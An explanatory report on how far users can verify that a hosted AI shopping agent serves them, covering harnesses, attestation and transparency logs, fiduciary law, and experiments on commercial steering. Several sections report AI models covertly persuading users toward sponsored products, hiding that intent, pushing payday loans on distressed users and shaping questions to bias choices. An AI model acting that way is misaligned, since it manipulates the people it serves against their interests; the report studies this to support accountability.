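# How far a provider can prove that a hosted AI agent serves its user

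## What runs behind a hosted agent, and the tools for checking it

A hosted AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as answering a question or making a booking, by calling a large language model on someone else's computers. The owners of those computers can change the model, the instructions that precede the user's request, or the records of what the agent did, without the user seeing the change. Someone who plans to rely on the agent could reasonably demand proof of how its makers trained the model, which instructions the agent follows and what it did, as well as proof that nobody has changed it unannounced.

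Cryptographers and chip makers have built tools relevant to each of these points. What a tool can prove depends on which part of the agent it applies to, so this section describes the parts first.

### One request for headphones

Suppose a user asks a shopping app to buy the best over-ear headphones under $150. The app sends the request over an encrypted connection to a gateway, an intermediary that checks the user's account, counts usage and passes the request on. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that such a gateway ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so it holds the whole exchange in readable form and can rewrite it. They studied gateways between an agent program and the company serving the model, but a gateway at the user's end can also read and rewrite whatever passes through it. Its operator could alter an order while keeping the format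 valid. If the operator altered only orders above $100, a tester who sent a hundred cheaper ones would find nothing wrong.

The gateway sends the request to the deployer, the company that built the shopping agent. The deployer's server runs the harness, the program around the model. A language model on its own only produces text and retains nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure that turns the model into an agent with memory and tools, able to work through many steps. Here the harness gathers the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), whatever it has stored about this user, a description of the available tools (search the shop, open a product page, place an order) and the user's sentence. It sends all of this to the provider, the company that trained the model and runs it.

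The model's first output is a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the harness to search the shop. The harness runs the search, appends the results to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, as Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Some rounds later, one of the calls is an order, and the final message reads, "I ordered pair B for $139. It was the best match." That message travels back through the deployer and the gateway, and it may be the only evidence the user has apart from the parcel.

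One company can be both provider and deployer, but usually two are involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty widely used agents, most of which run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Index notes that a business building an agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and that the platform cannot foresee every use. So a shopping company may sincerely promise an unbiased agent without ever having been able to examine the model behind it.

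### The response as a function of its parts

The response *y* depends on six things:

*y = F(W, S, M, U, H, R)*

*W* is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. *S* is the system prompt, *M* the memory, *U* the user's message, *H* the harness and *R* the randomness in sampling. Sampling is random because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and a program then draws one. If every input is fixed, including *R*, the output is the same each time, apart from variation caused by small differences in how machines do arithmetic.

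*F* hides the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a learned function from a context to an output, and the harness as the system that determines what enters the context, which tools the model may call and when the run ends. In those terms, round *t* of the headphones task looks like this:

*c₁ = H(S, M, U)*

*yₜ = f_W(cₜ; Rₜ)*

*cₜ₊₁ = H(cₜ, oₜ)*

Here *cₜ* is the text the model receives, *f_W* is the model with weights *W*, and *oₜ* is the result the shop returns for the tool call in *yₜ*. The six-part formula omits these results because they enter through the harness, but they considerably affect what the agent buys.

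| Part | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider; the deployer picks among the models on offer | A model name, at most |
| System prompt | The deployer, and the provider for any text it adds | Usually nothing |
| Memory | The deployer, through the harness | Whatever the app displays |
| User message | The user, until it leaves the device | The words typed, which may differ from the words that arrived |
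| Harness | The deployer | Sometimes its source code, but not the running copy |
| Randomness | The deployer or provider sets the sampling options; the provider's machines make the draw | Nothing |
| Tool results | The shop | The shop's public page, but not the copy the agent received |

The rows of the table partly overlap. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes in the harness sampling settings, such as temperature (which controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn), and the rules for routing subtasks to different models. A change to *H* can therefore change which *W* runs.

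Of the thirty agents in the index, ten show detailed traces of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI reasoning models of that year and counted between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for each token of the answer. They grant that providers have ordinary reasons for hiding intermediate text, which is long and messy and would help competitors copy the system. Hiding it also lets developers replace models, prompts and tools without changing the interface, which is convenient for engineering but also makes silent updates possible.

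Publishing an agent's harness only partly helps users check it. The agent Bolin describes is about as favourable a case as exists, because its harness is open source and runs on the user's own machine. But OpenAI's server still arranges the parts of the final prompt and supplies the system message, which takes priority over the user's words. The model's reasoning comes back encrypted, as does part of the condensed history that replaces a conversation once it grows too long. The provider also keeps the weights, the random draws and the highest-ranking instructions.

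Suppose that in the earlier purchase, pair A, at $119, would have suited the user better than pair B. Perhaps someone trained the weights to favour B's brand, or the system prompt names it as a partner. The memory might contain a preference for the brand that the user never expressed. The harness might have dropped pair A from the search results before the model received them, or passed the comparison to a cheaper and worse model. The choice could also be due to chance in sampling. The user reads the same message in all these cases, so they can't tell from *y* which one occurred.

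The shop may also be responsible. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a simulated platform whose interests conflicted with the buyer's. With no interference, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting bought the best product every time. Labelled sponsored slots near the top of the results cut that rate to 63.3%. Moving one inferior product into such a slot raised its purchases from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. When the platform ranked its preferred products first, the agent bought the best product 75% of the time, although it could re-sort the list.

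*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a "Sponsored" tag makes agents less likely to pick a product, which appears to contradict *CAVEAT*. But the sponsored slots in *CAVEAT* combine the label with a place near the top, and the earlier experiments also found large effects of position, so position may have outweighed the label. The two papers also tested different models. More importantly here, the position effects varied from model to model, so a user may receive different headphones after a provider swaps one model for another, even if nobody wrote a disloyal instruction.

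### The cryptographic tools

A user cannot tell from an answer alone what produced it, so they need evidence to accompany the answer. Most of that evidence relies on a few constructions that build on one another.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If the deployer changes one comma in the system prompt, the hash changes completely, and there is no publicly known way to find two files with the same hash. The user must trust that no one has secretly found one, and that the reference hash came from a reliable source. The hash alone doesn't show who wrote the file or when.

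A commitment is a short published value that fixes a file without revealing it. In a simple version, the provider hashes the file together with a long random number and publishes the result. It can later reveal the file and the number so that anyone can check the match. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short secret, such as a one-sentence system prompt, by hashing likely candidates. A commitment prevents the provider from later passing off a different file as the original, but it doesn't prove that the provider actually runs the committed file, so the user still has to trust the provider on that.

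Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the public one, which anyone can use to check that a message was signed with the private key and hasn't changed since. The check doesn't show whether the message is true. The user also has to trust that the signer has kept the private key secret and that the public key belongs to the company named on it.

A Merkle tree lets one hash stand for many records. To build one from four order receipts, a provider hashes each receipt, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single value, the tree head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that any change to a record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the head. Someone who noted the head on Monday can therefore detect on Friday that a receipt has changed.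 This depends on the hash function and on having noted the right head.

A transparency log is a public list of records built on such a tree, with a head that the log's operator signs. Short proofs let outsiders check that a record is in the log and that the log has only grown, so they can detect it if the operator removes or rewrites an entry. Someone has to run these checks, and different readers have to compare heads, because a dishonest operator might show one version to the user and another to an auditor. Independent witnesses who countersign each head reduce that risk. The proofs do not show whether an entry is true, and a false entry stays in the log permanently.

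A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider could prove this statement: "I know weights that match the commitment I published in June, and running them on this prompt gives this output." The user would learn that the June weights produced the recommendation of pair B, but nothing else about the weights. The user would then have to trust the mathematics, the software that implements it and, in some schemes, whoever generated the initial parameters, rather than the provider's word. The proof covers only the statement as written, so it doesn't rule out a hidden instruction inside the prompt unless the statement covers the prompt too. For large models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

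### The hardware tools

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging features are off, and the hardware can produce signed proof of which code is running. The user must trust the chip's design and its maker, and accept that physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, for example) may get around the isolation. Large AI models run mostly on separate accelerator chips, so the protection must also cover those chips and the data moving between them and the main processor.

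The signed proof is called an attestation. The hardware computes a measurement, a hash of the software loaded into the TEE, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues stress that something other than the component itself normally vouches for it. Each layer measures the one above before starting it, and the manufacturer vouches for the lowest. A user who accepts the result is trusting that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key and that the hardware measures correctly. The attestation also covers only what was measured. If the program loads the model's weights from disk after it starts, a hash of the program leaves them out unless the program itself checks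 them.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be sound for a guarantee to hold. Xie and colleagues include the program that does the checking, which is easy to overlook. If the deployer wrote the shopping app and the app contains the checker, a green tick on the user's screen is only the deployer's own claim that the check passed.

### A signed claim and independent evidence

The agent reported that it bought pair B for $139. Suppose the deployer signs a record of the purchase at that price, and the user verifies the signature. If the shop had charged $129 and the deployer had kept the other $10, the deployer could have signed the same record with the same key, and the signature would still be valid. The user therefore cannot tell from the check whether the deployer is honest. The signature is still useful because the deployer cannot later deny having made the statement, which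 will matter if contrary evidence turns up.

Contrary evidence could come from the shop. If the shop signs a receipt for $129 with its own key, the deployer cannot produce a signed receipt for $139, because it does not hold that key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol based on this principle. The service that receives an agent's call signs what it observed, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a transparency log. Figuera objects that in ordinary monitoring, the code that misbehaves also writes the record. The same objection applies to the action traces that ten of the thirty indexed agents show their users, however detailed the traces are.

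Figuera describes gaps in the shop's receipts. A shop that colludes with the deployer can sign any price, and an action that never reaches a cooperating service leaves no receipt. Shops also have little reason at present to issue receipts. In the headphones case, an honest receipt would prove what the agent bought and what the shop charged, but not why the agent passed over pair A.

A statement is evidence, rather than just a claim, if the party under suspicion could not have produced the same bytes had the statement been false, so its value depends on whom the user suspects. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a scheme in which a provider signs a value that binds a particular request to a particular response. The signature is good evidence against a meddling gateway, because the gateway lacks the provider's key and the signature no longer matches if it changes either one. If the user suspects the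 provider, the signature is only a claim. Guan states that a malicious signer's attestation proves only that this signer signed, and that the scheme does not show which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt.

Published promises count as claims. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. It may well be keeping that promise, but a user outside the company cannot tell, and could not even if OpenAI signed the page.

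Attestation by a TEE counts as evidence because the signing key traces back to the chip maker and the provider should not be able to extract it. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device allows a number of attacks, so someone might trust a machine on their own premises but distrust the same machine in someone else's hands. A hosted agent usually runs on a machine in a building controlled by the provider or its cloud supplier.

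### Which code runs, and whether it is good

Xie and colleagues describe a remaining limit of attestation when they write that it "proves code identity, not benignity". For example, the deployer could run the shopping harness inside a TEE and include in the measured software a system prompt that says "when two products are within 20% of each other in price, buy the partner's". The measurement would match the published one because the deployer is running exactly what it published, and the manufacturer's signature would be genuine. Every check would correctly pass, but the user would still get pair B. Attestation would expose the deployer if it ran a different prompt from the one it published.

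Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it builds into software with that measurement. This is feasible for a small program. Xie and colleagues designed an attested gateway with a trusted path of only 851 lines. When they planted ten violations in it as a test, one off-the-shelf coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Model weights are much harder to inspect, since the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A single hash can verify that no parameter has changed, but an auditor cannot read through the parameters to find a preference between two pairs of headphones.

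## What it means for an agent to serve its user

Even if an auditor found a preference for pair B in the weights, they would still need a standard for calling it a fault, since any shopping agent has to prefer something. For human agents, the legal standard is the duty of loyalty, and much of the writing on whom an AI agent works for starts from that duty.

### The duty of loyalty

In common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law, classes the relationship as fiduciary, which means the agent must act for the principal's benefit. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), this duty bars the agent from taking a material benefit from deals made for the principal, supporting the other side in them, competing with the principal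 or helping a competitor. The duty also bars the agent from using the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a simple example of a breach. A principal sets aside $10,000 for a hundred widgets. The agent buys them for $9,000, charges the principal the full $10,000 and keeps the $1,000 difference. The deployer who pays $129 for headphones and records $139 is doing the same thing.

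The duty of loyalty exists because nobody can write complete instructions. An agent told to send a document overnight has to pick a courier, and the law lets it make any choice it reasonably understands the principal to want. Loyalty limits how the agent may use that freedom. It can choose a more expensive courier because the document is urgent, but not because the courier pays it a commission.

An agent can breach its duty of loyalty without causing a loss. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) describes a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. Even if the venture succeeds, she is in breach because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision. By that rule, a human buyer who secretly took a commission on pair B would be disloyal even if pair B were the better pair. To judge the buyer's loyalty, the user would have to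 know why the buyer chose pair B, not just whether it was a good choice.

### Whose agent the system prompt makes it

Riedl and Desai apply the duty to an AI agent that a user asks to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and this agent looks helpful and harmless because the user gets the item within budget and doesn't know about the lower offer.

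The deployer can produce this outcome with one sentence in the system prompt. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Riedl and Desai examined, ranks the platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. In one example that OpenAI marks as acceptable, a customer asks a shop's assistant about a competitor, and the assistant steers the customer back to the shop's own products. Riedl and Desai observe that this assistant represents the seller. If a company offered an agent to help people shop, and secretly gave it a similar instruction, the agent would be working for the company and "not entirely for the user".

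The same words from an agent can be proper in one product and disloyal in another, depending on what the deployer has led the user to believe. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, recommends that policymakers ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

A provider can also cause the problem without any commercial motive. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a variant in which the agent pays $350 for a record player that another shop sells for $300. It does so because the more expensive shop has pledged to help end animal cruelty, and the provider trained the model to give weight to that cause. Some users would be pleased with this choice, but neither the provider nor the agent asked them first.

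### Should the duty apply to AI?

Software can't consent to being an agent or be sued for abusing the role, as a human can, so someone else has to bear the duty to the user. Much of the disagreement is about who that should be.

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to the software. They fear that courts would drift towards treating programs as legal persons, and that companies would then blame the program. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot promised a customer a refund policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it still had to honour the promise. Desai and Riedl would instead use loyalty as a specification for developers, who would train models to avoid conflicts of interest and might be able to show that they had done so.

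Lange places the duty on the company that controls the system. The company decides how the assistant behaves and when it changes, while users come to rely on those decisions without being able to inspect them. Control alone doesn't create a fiduciary duty, since employers also have a lot of control, so the argument depends on what Lange calls an undertaking. A company that designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user has in effect promised that it will, regardless of the terms of service. Lange derives duties of care, good faith and candour from this undertaking, alongside loyalty. Candour includes telling users about material changes such as model updates, ideally in advance.

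Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar position by arguing from the way chatbots imitate human advisers. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the companies would owe it. Erickson also rejects the objection that the standard is unworkable, because law firms and medical practices already meet one like it. This second answer is somewhat hasty, since a medical practice does not see millions of patients at once.

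More serious objections come from Lina Khan and David Pozen, two legal scholars who argued in 2019 against an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. As Lange summarises them, the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, nobody could enforce the duty at such scale, and the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by applying the duty only to assistants that people use over long periods. But the objection about conflicts of interest applies to those assistants too, and Lange partly concedes it. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged has built its own interest into the training target. Under fiduciary doctrine, a fiduciary must eliminate or neutralise a conflict, or stop the activity.

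Under agency law, a single errand is enough to create the duty, but software cannot be the agent. Lange's version holds a company responsible instead, but its narrower scope may not cover the buyer of headphones, who might use the tool only once.

Kolt doubts that the usual means of controlling agents (incentives, monitoring and penalties) will work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions no one can interpret. Kolt raises the option of a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which the agent would have to explain how its actions promote the user's interests. The agent's explanation is only a claim in the sense used earlier, so the presumption would be more useful if the provider had to rebut it with evidence.

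### How well steering works

These arguments would matter less if users could spot a disloyal recommendation and ignore it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether they can in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people who regularly read eBooks. Each participant browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

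| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

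Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, as most did. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuading model reported any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the model was told to hide its intent. Hiding its intent made the model less persuasive, but it still persuaded far more people than the search page, whose result was not significantly above chance.

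The result for labels suggests that disclosure may not solve the problem. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Yet the legal duty of loyalty generally allows an agent to profit if the principal consents, so a clear label might remove the breach of duty while leaving most of the steering in place.

It is less clear whether the participants lost anything. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points in those groups. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can redirect people's choices, but only weak evidence that this left them worse off. Under Lange's rule about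 the trustee, the secret version would be disloyal whether or not it did.

The persuading models in that study had explicit orders, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a suggestion is often enough. The paper describes seven situations in which an advertiser's interests conflict with a user's, including hiding a product's flaw, failing to disclose sponsorship, and selling a service for a task the model could do itself. In the main experiment, a system prompt encouraged but did not require a flight-booking assistant to favour certain airlines. The assistant then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

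Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). Providers have since released newer models, so the individual rates are dated, but the same sentence in a system prompt had very different effects on different models. A user who could read the prompt would therefore not know from it how the agent would behave.

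*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) soon repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. It also tested adding a sentence of at most thirty tokens to the user's request, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser only cut the open-weight rate to 20.1%. For GPT-4o, the table request also worked better than an instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer, which cut the rate from 45% to 26%.

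The baseline for the same answers was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model graded them, but all three graders classified almost no picks as sponsored after the table prompt. A more important limit is that the prompt names price as the criterion and the model is given both flights. A request for the "best" headphones has no such simple criterion, and a table cannot include a pair that the harness removed before the model received the list.

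Payday loans are the exception. When a user in financial distress asked for help and the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues tried their short prompts only on flights. They argue that education and price comparison would not help this borrower, who is in no position to shop around, and that safety training is the only remaining control.

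### An influence that nobody ordered

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended, and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins.

If that explanation is right, an inspector reading Grok's system prompt would have found no order to consult Musk. The behavior would also not be a secret loyalty, which someone has to train in deliberately. The user is in much the same position either way, because the owner's opinions shaped the answer without the user asking for them. Erickson suggests that Grok could remind people who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. That would be a reasonable disclosure, but a company can make it only if it knows about the bias, and xAI says it did not plan the bias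 in this case.

### Loyalty is not obedience

A loyal agent can refuse its principal. Riedl and Desai make loyalty subject to the law, so an agent that won't help with a fraud is still loyal. Erickson compares such an agent to a lawyer whose client asks how to commit a crime, or a doctor whose patient asks for advice on self-harm. Few people would expect either to comply. For legal but risky things, such as buying a vape, Erickson would have the agent warn the user and then provide the information, since a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. Whether the agent should refuse or only warn depends on how severe and likely the harm is, and on whether it falls on the user or on other people.

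An agent can therefore refuse to harm others and still be loyal, but it is disloyal if it quietly buys the $350 record player, even out of kindness to animals. One practical difference is that the user knows to look elsewhere after an open refusal, but not after a silent substitution, because they think they got what they asked for.

These exceptions make "serves the user" difficult to write down as a property that anyone could prove. A first attempt might be:

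*a = arg max over x in P of E[V(x) | K]*

An agent serves its user if, given what it knows (*K*), it picks the action (*a*) with the highest expected value for the user from the set of actions it may take (*P*). The value of an action *x* to the user is written *V(x)*.

The provider usually defines *P*. A rule against helping with fraud and a rule against mentioning a competitor's prices both remove actions from the set, and the formula treats them alike. The law distinguishes between such rules in some cases, but in others it is ambiguous or has no relevant provision.

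Nobody can observe *V* directly, and the conversation may not reveal it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows this with two fictional pairs of headphones, priced at $103 and $114. The $114 pair is more comfortable, the $103 pair is much better on another quality, and battery life is equal. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two simulated users truthfully answer "comfort", and the agent recommends the $114 pair to both. The first user cares most about comfort, and the $114 pair is worth 0.801 to that user, compared with 0.530 for the $103 pair. The second cares most about the quality the agent left out, so the $114 pair is worth only 0.525 to that user, compared with 0.760 for the $103 pair. The two transcripts are identical, so no auditor could tell from them which user the agent had served well.

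The agent also influences *K* through the questions it asks. In a test on 40 simulated cases, Li told a model to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not about its rival's. The model that made the final choice, which did not know which product was sponsored, then picked the sponsored one in 70% of cases, up from 40%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's commercial interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed no choices. Li invented the users and their preferences, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real shoppers, but the example of the two identical transcripts doesn't depend on it.

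An agent could score perfectly on the formula and still break the stricter legal rule by picking the best product while secretly taking a commission. A further condition could require the agent's choice to stay the same when only the sponsor changes. Salvi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues could look for an effect of the sponsor on the choice because they assigned sponsors at random. A user who makes one purchase has no second run to compare it with.

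### Four claims that someone could check

A provider that cannot prove "this agent serves you" can still try to prove narrower claims about files and events. Four such claims then replace the demand for loyalty, and evidence could disprove each one.

| Subject | What the provider would have to show | What a false claim could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training lineage | The weights that answered came from this recorded history of data, code and earlier models | Extra training data that favours pair B's brand |
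| Instructions | This is all the text that the provider and deployer placed before the request | A secret order to prefer a partner's products |
| Records | This list contains every action the agent took for the user, unaltered | A $129 purchase billed at $139 |
| Updates | The weights, instructions and harness have not changed since this date, except as announced | A swap to a model that follows sponsors more readily |

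The claims about records and updates come closest to existing duties. An agent that takes a secret profit breaches its duty, and a complete record with the shop's own receipt would expose the profit. An unannounced model swap violates the candour that Lange describes. The claim about instructions addresses the secret system prompt that Riedl and Desai discuss. The claim about lineage would help when the preference is in the model's weights rather than the prompt.

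None of the claims covers the user's interests, so they miss several ways an agent can fail its user. A provider can satisfy the claim about instructions by publishing an instruction to favour a partner, and the results with labelled books suggest that many users would still follow the recommendation. The claims can also be true when the agent fails to ask a question it should have asked, or when it is honest but bad at choosing headphones.

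They also leave out motive, which is central to the legal duty. A lineage record may show which data a company used, but not that it chose them to keep users engaged. In the Grok case there may have been no motive to find, and a reader could not have predicted from a complete list of the training data alone that the model would look up Musk's views.

None of the four claims about the purchase covers confidentiality, which is on Kolt's list. A deployer could prove all four and still use what the user told the agent to write personalised advertising or train its next model.

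## Hardware attestation of the running service

Companies built most of the hardware systems that could help prove the four claims because customers wanted confidentiality. Banks and hospitals want to use large models without letting the operator read their data, so several providers now run models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). A customer can check what software is running there before sending any data. The same check is relevant to a user who worries more about hidden instructions and silent updates than about secrecy.

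*OpenPcc* (2026) describes one such system in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The system uses hardware that anyone can buy: an Intel processor with a protection called TDX, and NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for AI. The alternative to hardware protection is to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, which is very slow. According to *OpenPcc*, a system that does this, THOR, generates about 0.2 tokens per second, while the OpenPcc prototype generated 88 for a single stream of requests.

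### A verified session, step by step

OpenPcc has an inference node that runs the model, a gateway that relays encrypted traffic, and a client that does the checking. Suppose for now that the client runs on the headphones buyer's own phone.

The procedure starts with a reproducible build. The provider publishes the node's source code and build instructions, and anyone who follows them should get a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers insert details such as the time of day. Without a reproducible build, an auditor can read the published source but can't tell whether the running file came from it. In a table comparing seven systems, *OpenPcc* gives its own design the top rating for reproducible builds. But it says in its section on future work that the prototype boots from a Debian Linux image that doesn't meet this standard, and that nobody has yet solved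 the problem for a complete system at production scale.

Next the provider publishes the measurement, the hash that the hardware should report when this software is running. It should use a public log, because a provider that told each user privately which hash to expect could build a special version for one user and give them that version's hash, and their checks would pass. *OpenPcc* proposes that an independent operator sign the log so that clients can refuse any measurement missing from it, but leaves building the log to future work.

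The provider then launches the software in the processor's TEE. TDX encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others) with keys that never leave the processor. Without this step, the operator could start the right program, let everyone measure it, and then read its memory or patch the running copy. The designers also removed remote login, the command shell and the package manager from the image, because encryption would be little help if an administrator could log in.

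The GPU needs its own attestation, because a client that checked only the processor could not tell whether the protected virtual machine was passing the buyer's request to a GPU with altered firmware or an open debugging port. In the H100's confidential mode, the processor and the GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU produces a signed report on its firmware and settings. The node sends the processor's and GPU's reports to Intel's online verification service, which returns one signed token covering both.

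The token also has to be recent, so the verifier includes a nonce, a random number used only once, in what it signs. Without a nonce or an expiry time, someone who had extracted a key from a node could present that node's old attestation for years, even after the provider had fixed the weakness. In OpenPcc the nonce comes from Intel's service, and the gateway may hand out the same token for up to five minutes. Phala's *Private Inference*, a product page from a company that sells a similar service, describes a stricter check, where the client requests a report with a fresh nonce and verifies it locally.

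So far the buyer's phone has proof that a good machine exists somewhere, and a public key for encrypting the request, but nothing connects the two. The provider could attest an honest node and supply the key of a different machine, which would then decrypt the request and answer however it liked. OpenPcc prevents this by putting the following value in the signed token:

*d = SHA-512(n ‖ k)*

Here *n* is the nonce, *k* is the node's public key, and the bars mean the two are joined end to end. The node generates its key pair at startup and keeps the private half inside the TEE, so only that node can read what the phone encrypts with *k*. The provider could instead issue a certificate for the key, as websites do, but then the buyer would have to trust the provider again.

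The phone now makes three checks:

- It verifies Intel's signature on the token. Without this, anyone could write a token.
- It compares the token's contents with a policy that lists the expected measurement and requires debugging to be off. Without this, a genuine machine running the wrong software would pass.
- It recomputes *d* from the nonce and the key it received. Without this, it would miss a substituted key.

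The prototype's rather lenient policy accepts processors that Intel labels "OutOfDate", so a machine without the latest security fixes can pass. This is a concern because researchers have found attacks on this kind of hardware. According to the paper's security analysis, the measurements cover firmware, kernel and application code, but the description of the working client mentions only a digest of the virtual machine's firmware. If the client compares nothing else, the operator could alter the program that serves the model without failing the check.

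Some services do the checking for the user. In the system that OpenGradient documents, a registry validates each TEE when it joins, and clients get the TEE's keys from the registry. This is quicker, but the user has to trust the registry's validation.

The phone derives a shared key and encrypts the request for headphones only after all three checks pass. If it sent the request first, a failed check would come too late to protect the buyer's privacy and perhaps to stop the order. The answer comes back encrypted under the same key, so the buyer knows that it came from the attested node and that the gateway did not change it.

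### The measured overhead

*OpenPcc* reports tests on a single server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, 256 GiB of memory and one H100 GPU. The model was Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The client ran on the same server, so the timings exclude internet delays. For comparison, the researchers ran the model behind the same gateway with the protections on both chips turned off. They tested 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and batch size (1 to 64 simultaneous requests), and took the median of 50 measurements for each.

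Obtaining the attestation was by far the slowest part. It took about 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start, including calls to Intel's and NVIDIA's services. The client's three checks took only 1.53 milliseconds. If *N* requests share one token, the cost in milliseconds per request is:

*2,032 / N + 1.53*

That comes to 21.9 milliseconds per request over a hundred requests and 3.6 over a thousand. If a purchase took ten calls to the model and nobody else shared the token, each call would take about 205 milliseconds longer. The buyer would wait about two extra seconds in total, which seems tolerable when buying a pair of headphones.

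The protections slowed the system only slightly. The protected system took longer to produce its first token, by a median of 6.73% across the 16 combinations, and then generated text 3.78% more slowly. The largest increase in the initial wait was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt. Percentages exaggerate the effect on such short requests. With four of them at once, the wait rose from 31.1 to 35.6 milliseconds. With 64 long prompts, it rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds. In that last case, the gateway slowed generation far more than the encryption did, because routing traffic through it reduced each stream from 63 tokens per second to 26, whether or not the protections were on.

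*OpenPcc* reports that its figures agree with earlier measurements of the same kind of hardware by Chrapek and colleagues. The overhead is probably low because the weights stay in the GPU's memory once loaded, so encryption slows only the transfer of comparatively small amounts of data between the two chips.

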